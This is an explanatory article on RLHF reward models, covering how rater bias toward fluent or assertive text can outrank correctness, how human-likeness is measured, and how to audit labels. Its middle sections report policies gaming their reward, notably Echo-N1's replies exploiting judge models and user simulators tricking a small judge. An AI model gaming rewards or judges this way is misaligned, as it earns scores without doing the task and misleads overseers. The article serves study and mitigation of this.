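# Reward models that prefer human-sounding text to correct text: how it happens, how to test for it and how to correct it

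## How a reward model is trained and what its score is meant to stand for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants train this network on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it famous. It is attractive because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when nobody could write down a formula for "better". But people respond to how an answer reads as well as to whether it is right, and a false answer can still sound natural, confident and friendly. If the reward model scores answers by how they sound, training will push the assistant toward text that reads well, whether or not it is correct.

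Developers want the score to respond to style, up to a point. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For example, a warm reply may serve a user panicking about the next day's presentation better than a curt one. A reward model can therefore favor warmth without being faulty, but it is a problem if warmth, length or confidence can outweigh an error in the reply.

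### From sampled answers to a trained assistant

Later work follows the pattern set by two OpenAI papers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with small differences in how it collected the data.

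The process starts from a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. Developers collect several answers to each prompt. In the summarization work, these came from the current model, earlier versions and the Reddit users who wrote the posts. For InstructGPT, each labeler saw four to nine answers to a prompt.

Next, paid labelers choose which outputs they prefer. The summarization team's labelers compared two summaries at a time, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked all the answers to each prompt, covering about 33,000 prompts. Each preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the labeler ranked higher, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

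The developers then train the reward model, which is a copy of the instruction-following model with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by a small layer that outputs a single number. Last, they train the language model whose answers will be scored, called the policy. This stage uses no human labels. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

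The method worked very well at producing text that raters like. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Labelers also preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

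### Turning choices into scores

The link between choices and scores is a statistical model named after Bradley and Terry. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

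The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

To fit the network, developers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predicted the choice. For one pair the loss is

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the second case, the training step moves the two scores toward the right order. The standard training objective is the average of this loss over all pairs.

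The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to both scores does not change it, and the amount added could differ between prompts, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. So a score of 3 for an answer about medicine and a score of 1 for a poem do not show that the medical answer is better. Both OpenAI teams chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

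The network can't learn how much a quality is worth from a pair of answers that share it equally. If both answers are correct, for example, the pair carries no information about the value of correctness, and some other difference, such as length or tone, has to account for the choice.

### What the policy is trained to maximize

The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Its usual objective is to maximize

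E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt and y is the answer that the policy π writes to it. E[r(x, y)] is the average score over many prompts and answers. π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference's probability for the same answer, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

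Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the two terms into a single divergence, between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference model. A divergence is smallest when its two sides are equal, so the best policy is that reweighted copy:

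π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for the answer by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged because Z(x) cancels it, so here too only score differences within a prompt matter.

The exponential in the optimal policy amplifies small differences in reward. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose that answer 52.5% of the time, a preference few people would notice in a table of labels. With β at 0.05, the value in the main summarization runs, the optimal policy makes that answer 7.4 times as likely as the other. Real training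 only approximates the optimal policy, but a bias that is hard to see in the labels can still be obvious in the finished assistant.

### Objective, choice and score

A reward model's score is a prediction of raters' choices, and those choices are evidence about the intended objective, which is what the designers want answers to be, such as correct and useful. The summarization work is an unusually clear example. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment, hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves, and trained a network to predict the labelers' choices. Both they and the InstructGPT team measured agreement between these steps, for which guessing would give 50%.

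| Who agreed with whom | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other, Reddit summaries | 73% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Labelers with researchers, same kind of summaries | 77% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Labelers with each other, Reddit training data | 72% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Labelers with each other, news summaries | 66.9% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Larger reward model with labelers, news summaries | 66.5% | Stiennon and colleagues |
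| Training labelers with each other, instructions | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Reward model with the labelers it learned from | 72.4% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Reward model with labelers left out of its training | 69.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |

On these figures, a reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. None of the rows compares a choice with an independent record of which answer was correct, so the figures don't show whether a higher score means a more correct answer. The first row also shows that the objective itself can be unclear. The researchers agreed with each other on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement was oversight, though discussion may also simply make people conform.

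Raters can make choices that don't match the objective even when they make no mistakes. During training, InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model had learned from choices made under the earlier priority. In the summarization work, labelers received a list of qualities to weigh, with more weight for those near the top, and clarity was above accuracy. Raters can also prefer a wrong answer because its error is hard to see, and only a separate check of correctness will show how often this happens.

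If the better answers in the sampled pairs also tend to be longer, the labels cannot fully separate length from quality. Summaries in the Reddit work had to fit within 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer summaries within that limit could cover more of the post. Length differences explained about a third of the larger feedback-trained model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart.

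Given such a sample, the network may learn the easier cue. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by having labelers make small improvements to existing summaries. When the improvement made a summary longer, the larger reward model and human judges each preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version 66% of the time and the human judges 76%. The researchers also took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the spoiled version about two times in three, presumably because its training posts leaned heavily toward relationship advice, where that question is a natural ending. The larger model mostly got these right, so scale helps with some cues of this kind.

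Finally, the policy can produce answers unlike any that the labelers saw, and the score for such an answer is a guess. In the summarization work, the scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences under heavy optimization.

One InstructGPT failure may have begun with the instructions given to labelers. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that the labelers may have rewarded hedging, which would have taught the reward model to score it highly. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how a sensible instruction could lead a model to hedge out of habit.

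### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In statistics, a model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. For example, among all the pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, raters pick the first answer 70% of the time. People also call a reward miscalibrated when its ranking of answers departs systematically from the intended objective. A reward model can be completely miscalibrated in this second sense even if its probabilities match raters' choices perfectly.

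Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with a correct answer in clumsy prose and a wrong answer in fluent prose, and raters choose the fluent answer for 70 of them. A reward model scores the fluent answer 0.85 points higher in every pair. Since sigmoid(0.85) is about 0.70, its predicted probability matches the raters' choices, but it ranks the wrong answer above the correct one in all 100 pairs.

The training loss does not prevent this. Its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of choice, so a better fit reproduces the raters' error more closely. More labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of the 70% more precise. A reward model can also rank answers well but give the wrong probabilities. Doubling all the scores of a well-behaved model, for example, would make its probabilities far too confident without changing its ranking. A claim that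 a reward model is calibrated is therefore clearer if it states whether the probabilities were compared with raters' choices or with correctness.

### Other sources of reward in 2026

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer or run tests, and developers train directly on the result. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned to produce long chains of reasoning through rule-based rewards. According to Lambert, R1's last training stage combined checkable rewards with preference reward models, because general requests have no answer key. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It still learns a reward implicitly, so errors in the labels also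 affect the policy.

Developers also use language models as judges. A model may grade an answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for that prompt, or choose the better of two answers, as a human rater would. Most popular open datasets for training directly on preference pairs now get their labels from a strong model in this second way. Such judges have their own biases. For example, Lambert notes that GPT-4, a common judge in earlier datasets, favored longer answers and answers that resembled its own.

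## Saying what "human-sounding" means and measuring it

To find out whether a reward model favors human-sounding answers, a tester first has to be able to say which of two answers sounds more human. That is harder than it looks, because people use the phrase for at least three properties:

- Human-like tone is how far a text reads as if a particular person, and not an impersonal source, had said it.
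- Typicality is how predictable a text is to a language model.
- Resemblance to human writing is how hard it is to tell a text apart from text that people really wrote.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. The three invented answers below give the same advice. The ratings beside them are guesses.

| Answer | Human-like tone | Typicality | Resemblance to human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
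| "Great question! I'd be happy to help. I'd give it about seven minutes." | High | High | Low, because the opening is stock chatbot phrasing |
| "Boil the egg for seven minutes." | Low | High | Unclear, since a cookbook or a model could have produced it |
| "lg egg, seven min frm boil, then cold tap" | Low | Low | High, because it looks like a note on a fridge |

Changing "seven" to "seventy" would make the advice in every row wrong without changing the tone. A test for one of the three properties could easily miss a preference for another. For example, comparing only chatty wording with plain wording would not show how the reward model scores the fridge note.

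### Human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured tone through the kind of speaker that a text suggests. They take a text s, put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of it, and use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compute how probable each resulting sentence is. Their score, HumT, is

HumT(s) = log [ (P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s) ].

A positive score means the text fits a human speaker better than an "it". For example, "Hello!" scores above zero, and a string of program code scores below. The researchers average each probability over 100 runs and use only the first 300 characters of the text, so a friendly sign-off at the end of a long answer does not affect the score.

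To check HumT scores against people's impressions, four students each rated 120 texts, half model outputs and half web text, as more likely to come from a humanlike or a non-humanlike source. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) above 0.6. Texts that most of them marked as humanlike had higher average scores, and the sign of the score matched their verdicts more often than expected by chance. The students already knew the project, which may have helped them agree. HumT can still be wrong about many individual texts even when the averages differ reliably, so it is safer for comparing thousands of answers than for ranking two.

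High-scoring texts contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more words that convey warmth. Low-scoring texts are longer and more analytical, with longer words and sentences. Cheng and colleagues also scored how close, warm, feminine or high in status a speaker sounds by changing the opening phrases they compared, for instance to "My friend said" and "The stranger said". HumT correlated at 0.87 with social closeness and −0.80 with status, but only 0.45 with warmth. Anyone worried about warmth should therefore measure it directly rather than rely on HumT.

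On matched prompts, text written by people had higher HumT scores than text from models. But model outputs scored higher than ordinary web text, most of which was also written by people, so a high HumT score is poor evidence that a person wrote something.

### Tone in preference data

Cheng and colleagues then compared chosen and rejected answers to the same prompts in five preference datasets. In all five, the chosen answers had a slightly less human-like tone on average. Three of the datasets (Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) were built for RLHF. The other two (LMSYS Chatbot Arena and PRISM) record the preferences of people using a range of chatbots. Across the whole study, the researchers scored more than 400,000 examples.

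The gap was widest in PRISM, at about 4%. Chosen answers averaged about 0.04, which makes a human speaker 1.04 times as likely as an "it", and rejected answers averaged about 0.08, or 1.08 times. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two means, but the paper concludes that chosen answers scored lower.) The 4% compares these likelihoods, not how often raters picked the less human-like answer.

The pattern varied somewhat with the prompt. For greetings in PRISM, the chosen answers were 3% more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the Arena data, chosen answers were less human-like in all ten topics, from coding to life advice, and the difference was significant in every topic except math. The raters' age, gender, race and familiarity with language models made no significant difference.

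This is good evidence against the claim that people reward chatbots for sounding like people, but weaker evidence that tone caused the choices. The compared answers shared a prompt but could differ in length and quality, and some of the paper's examples differ in more than tone. In one Arena pair, the rejected answer to a programming question offers help without giving any, while the chosen answer lists ways to do the job. In another, the rejected answer to a question about the model's age claims that it is 30. A rater could reject the first as useless and the second as false without minding their tone. Also, the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, came from an AI model rather than from people.

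Cheng and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training a model to sound less human. Their method, DumT, trains Llama 3 8B Instruct directly on 500 preference pairs in which the chosen answer also had the lower HumT score. The retrained model's answers scored lower on HumT. People then compared the original and retrained models' answers to 500 prompts on which the two clearly differed in tone, with three raters per prompt. The majority favored the retrained model on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, a gap that chance could explain.

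Some raters liked the original model for being friendly and casual, while others found it wordy or disliked a machine claiming to be sorry. The researchers also tried simply prompting a model to sound less human, but people disliked the stilted, robotic text this produced, so a lower score on this scale is evidently not always better.

### A benchmark that rewards tone by accident

The same experiment revealed a problem with RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. RewardBench consists of pairs of answers, one of which is labeled correct or better, and a reward model gets credit when it scores that answer higher. The benchmark can also score a model trained directly on preference pairs, using its implicit reward.

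After training on only 500 pairs of general chat preferences, the DumT model's overall accuracy was 70%, up from 65% for the original, but its accuracy on individual parts of the benchmark changed far more. On an easy set of chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 91% to 12%. On Math-PRM, a set of correct and incorrect math answers, it rose from 54% to 81%, though training on so few chat preferences is very unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics.

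Cheng and colleagues suspect that RewardBench partly measures style. The word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong Math-PRM answers and in almost none of the correct ones, so a rule that marked down any answer containing "I" would rank about 94% of the pairs correctly without checking the math. In the Chat part of RewardBench, the chosen answers have a significantly more human-like tone than the rejected ones, so training a reward model away from that tone lowers its score.

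Tone can't be the whole explanation, though. A control model trained on 500 random preference pairs had similar swings, scoring 22% on the easy chat comparisons and 91% on Math-PRM. Whatever the cause, a good RewardBench score does not show that a reward model is free of stylistic preferences, and some of the score may come from them.

HumT depends on what a small model rooted in American English learned about who tends to say what, and the researchers used it only on English text. It also measures only tone, so it isn't designed to detect other ways a text can seem human, such as working through a hard problem as a person would.

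### Typicality

For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, typicality is

typicality(y | x) = (1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Here p is the probability that a chosen language model, called the reader, gives to each token in light of everything before it. With the sign reversed, this is the average surprise per token, so a typical text is one with low surprise. If the three tokens of a short answer get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the average surprise is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or 0.92 nats. A nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms.

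Leaving the prompt out of this calculation is an easy mistake that spoils the result. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) describe making and fixing it in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, where they measured short stories by two families of small open models. Without the prompt, the reader model has no context for the first few tokens, so they are improbable whatever the story is about. This raises the per-token average more for short stories than for long ones. One output, the single word "Silence", scored 6.2 nats per token, while the corrected averages for stories were around 2. The fix is to put the prompt before the text, as the writer model had it, and average over only the text's tokens.

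The mistake would be especially harmful in a study of reward models. Long answers would look more typical than short ones, so a reward model that only favored length would appear to favor typical text.

The choice of reader also matters. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with later versions trained as assistants. They first measured surprise with an outside reader, the base model of the other family. By this measure, assistant training made stories more predictable, with surprise falling by 24 to 25% in the Zephyr family and 7 to 9% in the OLMo-2 family. They also compared each family's finished model with its own base model to see how familiar the stories had become within the family.

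The two measures gave opposite results for how training on preference pairs changed OLMo-2's stories. The stories became slightly less predictable to the outside model, with the drop from the base model shrinking from 9.2% to 7.0%, but much more familiar within the OLMo-2 family. A model also tends to give its own samples high probability, so the model that wrote the answers is a poor choice for scoring them.

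Good writing falls somewhere between the most probable text and the least probable. People do not always use the most probable next word, and text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which generated text was worse at both extremes. Whether raters favor typical text needs to be tested separately from whether reward models and model judges do.

### Resemblance to text that people wrote

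Only a record of a text's origin can show for certain who wrote it. From the words alone, a tester can measure how a detector or a person classifies the text, but that classification may be wrong.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had two versions of Llama 3 8B continue the opening sentences of 256 human-written passages. One was the base model, and the other was the instruction-tuned model, which had further training to follow requests. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave the base model's continuations an average probability of 96.7% of being human, compared with 30.3% for the instruction-tuned model's. For Pangram, another commercial detector, the figures were 98.8% and 17.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning, and to the surrounding context, than to machine authorship as such.

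These measurements suggest that the three properties also diverge in real text. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that assistant training made stories more typical. Cheng and colleagues think such training also gives chatbots a more human-like tone than web text. Yet it makes a detector score text as less human. The studies used different models and kinds of text, so the comparison is loose. Still, a designer who wanted "more human" output could push a model in opposite directions depending on the score used.

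### Rewarding human-likeness directly

Some developers want their systems to sound human and reward them for it. Their results show how well different definitions still identify human-sounding text once a policy is trained to satisfy them.

In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) used an early "human-likeness" reward to train chatbots to choose the next line of a conversation from 20 candidates. The reward was +1 for the line a person had actually said at that point and −1 for a line chosen at random from elsewhere. People had written both lines, so the reward measured how well a line fit the conversation, not whether a person had written it.

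Predicted rewards correlated at 0.90 to 0.91 with 15 judges' ratings of fluency, engagingness and consistency. The rated dialogues ranged from fully human ones to ones with random replies, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. On dialogues outside the training data, the best system picked the real line 32% of the time, compared with 5% for random choice.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained NatureSelect's companion chatbot of the same name to make small talk that could pass for a person's. The reward was 1 if a judge model rated a reply more likely human than machine-made, and 0 otherwise. The first judges were leading general-purpose models. During training, the reward kept rising while the replies grew strange. One reply starts by dismissing secular morality, piles up praise for the user and ends by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified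 it as human with 95% confidence. Its instructions listed fragmented phrasing as a warning sign, but its explanation cited the reply's fragments as proof of overflowing emotion.

Zhang and colleagues collected replies that had exploited the judge in this way and used them as a second, harder test. They also trained two judges of their own on human and machine dialogue, one given only the reply and the other given the conversation as well. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

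| Judge | Ordinary test set | Replies that had exploited a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Trained judge that sees only the reply | 91% | 91% |
| Trained judge that sees the conversation | 89% | 31% |

The judge that sees only the reply scored higher, but when the researchers trained against it, the policy learned to write natural-sounding lines with little regard for logic. High accuracy on a fixed collection of known exploits therefore did not prevent new ones. The paper describes this failure but doesn't quantify it. The researchers adopted the judge that sees the conversation, despite its score of 31%, and combined it with a separate reward for empathy. Because the final system used both rewards, it is hard to know how the chosen judge would have performed alone.

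Developers of user simulators, models that play the human side of a conversation, have had similar trouble. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training with rewards from a 3-billion-parameter judge. The policies produced overlong, repetitive and excessively polite replies, and some put several alternative lines in parentheses within one reply. Better filtering and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks, but the length reward led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

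Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, designed their reward with this danger in mind. A judge model gets a user's history and two replies, one from the real user and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulator's reply looks far more likely to be the real one. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4, the midpoint, earns 0.5. A score of 5 earns 0.67, and scores of 6 and 7 earn no more than that. The researchers added this cap because a reply that looks much more human than a human's is probably exploiting the judge, as had happened in early runs.

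Even with the cap, people asked to pick out the real user's chat message chose the simulator's 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the simulator seems to have matched people's idea of a user slightly better than real users did. For Reddit comments, the figure was 50%.

The score from a detector of machine text can also serve as a reward. *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outputs were significantly less coherent when the reward used the detector's score without added rules on the language.

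A detector can also limit how far a policy exploits another reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies this to a model that makes music with a person. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's output from real examples in the dataset, and the policy gets extra reward for output that resembles the data. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so it may catch new exploits as they appear. Each update also changes the reward, so the discriminator updates only once the policy has adapted to its current version. In a text model, this method might prevent the sort of nonsense seen in Echo-N1, but it would not catch a false answer in ordinary prose.

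### What to write down before testing

Song, Li and colleagues (2026) define human-likeness more carefully than most in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*. Their system writes private chat messages in Chinese, and they count behavior as human-like if it would be plausible for the given character, relationship, situation and medium. A dialogue scores zero if it contains a fatal failure, such as a contradiction of the character's role or unsafe advice. Otherwise it gets a weighted sum of ten scores, five for single turns and five for the whole dialogue. The separate scores let the researchers see which behavior is weak and shift the reward toward it.

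The best model with this training met the strict standard in 39% of test cases, compared with 32% for the best model without it. But the test uses the same ten scores as the reward, so the gain shows improvement only on the scores the model was trained to raise.

Their definition also shows that human-likeness can conflict with being informative. Each character has weak topics and limited knowledge, so an expert answer counts as a fault when the character wouldn't know it. But an assistant that people consult for facts should not withhold that answer.

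A designer can settle such matters in a few lines before testing a reward model. The note should name the property and how to measure it, the kinds of prompt it covers, and whether the designer wants the property there at all. For a general assistant, it might look like this:

| Property and measure | Prompts | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like tone, by HumT | Greetings and small talk | Yes, in moderation |
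| Human-like tone, by HumT | Factual and technical questions | No preference, and it must never outweigh an error |
| Typicality, by average surprise with the prompt in front | Stories and poems | No, as long as the text stays coherent |
| Resemblance to human writing, by a detector | All | No, because the assistant should not pass for a person |

The column for prompts matters as much as the others, because a single average over all prompts would mix a harmless preference for friendly greetings with a harmful preference for wrong answers that sound friendly.

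## Auditing the human labels against an independent check of correctness

When raters prefer a wrong answer in natural prose to a right answer in plain prose, they may have missed the error, or they may have seen it and liked the writing enough to overlook it. The label is the same in both cases and affects the reward model in the same way. The difference matters to the designer because raters who missed the error share the designer's goal and need help finding the correct answer, while raters who overlooked it want something the designer doesn't. To tell these cases apart, an audit needs a record of which answers were correct that doesn't come from the raters' choices.

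### Why choices alone do not reveal what raters want

This is an instance of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behavior is enough to infer a person's preferences without assuming something about the person's mistakes. Favoring the simplest explanation does not remove the need for that assumption.

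*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. In it, behavior is the output of a planner, which is whatever process turns a person's preferences into actions. Any set of preferences fits the observed behavior perfectly if it is paired with a planner that ignores preferences and always produces that behavior. In a less contrived example, someone who always picks what they like best behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what they like least.

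Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who didn't know that people underestimate how long work takes, and assumed that they act sensibly apart from random slips, might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that mistakes are random, so a mistake that always goes in the same direction looks like a preference.

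Shah and colleagues consider two assumptions that could get around the result. The first is that the person's choices are close to the best available. The second, which an audit can use, is that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. On factual questions with known answers, a designer can reasonably assume that raters want the right answer and measure how often, and in what circumstances, they fail to choose it. To apply the findings to other questions, the designer must also assume that raters err in much the same way on those, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, the mistakes raters make on arithmetic may be a poor guide to the mistakes they make on medical advice.

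### How a small change in error detection reverses the reward

Take an invented set of pairs in which answer A is right and plain, and answer B is wrong and natural. Raters catch B's error with probability c, and those who catch it choose A. Those who miss it choose B 80% of the time, because it reads better. The chance that A wins is therefore

P(A) = c + (1 − c) · 0.2.

The reward gap r(A) − r(B) that reproduces this win rate under the Bradley–Terry model is log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))).

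| Chance of catching the error | A wins | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 52% | +0.08 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 44% | −0.24 |

The rows differ only in how often the raters notice the error, not in the raters' tastes or values. A drop of ten percentage points in that rate is enough to switch the higher reward from the right answer to the wrong one. Training then magnifies the difference in reward. With β at 0.05 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy makes A about 5 times as likely as B in the top row, and B about 120 times as likely as A in the bottom row.

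In this example, let q be the chance that a rater who misses the error chooses the natural answer. B then wins with probability q(1 − c), and the labels measure only this product, not q or c separately. If B wins 48% of the time, raters may catch 40% of the errors and choose the natural answer 80% of the time when they miss one. They may also catch only 4% of the errors and have no preference for natural prose, since 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. Or they may catch every error and still choose B 48% of the time.

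Pairs in which both answers are right help to separate these explanations, because they contain no errors to catch. If the natural answer wins 80% of those pairs, q is 0.8 and c is 0.40. But someone first has to establish that both answers are right.

### What an independent check costs

An answer key is the cheapest check, and it works for math, code and factual questions with a single answer. For other prompts, a designer needs experts in the subject, or raters with sources and enough time to consult them.

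Checking labels independently can be expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) used three annotators, who read each question and the full response, inspected evidence, and recorded the web page and passage behind each verdict, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking 500 pairs of answers with ten claims per answer would cost $75,000. Two more annotators judged 50 of the claims again, and all three sets of factuality labels agreed on 94% of them. However, the new annotators worked from the passage used in the original judgment, so the 94% figure does not measure how often the original search found the wrong evidence.

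People miss errors even when they are looking for them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a recheck of DeFacto, a dataset of summaries in which people had already marked factual inconsistencies. A language model proposed as many candidate errors as it could, and human annotators removed the false alarms. They found inconsistencies in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto labels consistent, and the total number of marked errors rose by 31%. The annotators couldn't decide whether some candidates were errors, so an audit needs an "unclear" category. Errors that neither the model nor the people noticed would still be missing.

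Because of the cost, most audits will have to check a sample. It makes sense to include many pairs in which the better-sounding answer might be the wrong one, since those pairs show how raters trade style against correctness. The designer should also keep a random sample to estimate how common such pairs are in the data.

### Confident answers and the errors raters miss

The best direct evidence on how style affects error detection comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them from four language models and the rest from the reference texts. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of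 error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the prompt, lowered it much less.

A small penalty for factual errors could mean that the raters didn't care about them or didn't see them. To investigate, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and unsure, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers checked the resulting 1,500 texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The last column, added here, divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate.

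| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, per crowdworkers | Per the researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

The researchers found factual errors in about a quarter of the assertive texts, a higher rate than in texts written without any instruction. Yet the crowdworkers marked fewer errors in the assertive texts than in any other group. Complexity mattered much less. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts than in the simple ones, and the crowdworkers marked errors at nearly the same rate in both.

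The ratio is a rough guide to c, the chance of catching an error. In the invented example, the right answer would be chosen 27% of the time if c were 0.09, and 66% of the time if c were 0.57. The true detection rates could be lower than these ratios, since some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms. The two groups also checked different numbers of texts, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgments weren't strictly unbiased. Still, all the ratios except the one for cautious texts are far below 0.375, the point at which the reward in the example changes sign. These crowdworkers were also told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so people who are only choosing the answer they like better probably catch fewer errors.

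Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of cause is unclear, because good answers may come across as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. That fits the worry that training on preferences makes answers sound confident faster than it makes them better, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it.

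When the researchers showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant. They also marked it as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Their poor overall impression apparently affected their fact-checking, so ordinary raters' error marks are not an independent record of correctness. The researchers also found that people who had checked for errors gave quality scores that followed those errors more closely. Having raters look for errors before they choose is therefore an easy way to give errors more weight, though it only helps with the errors they can find.

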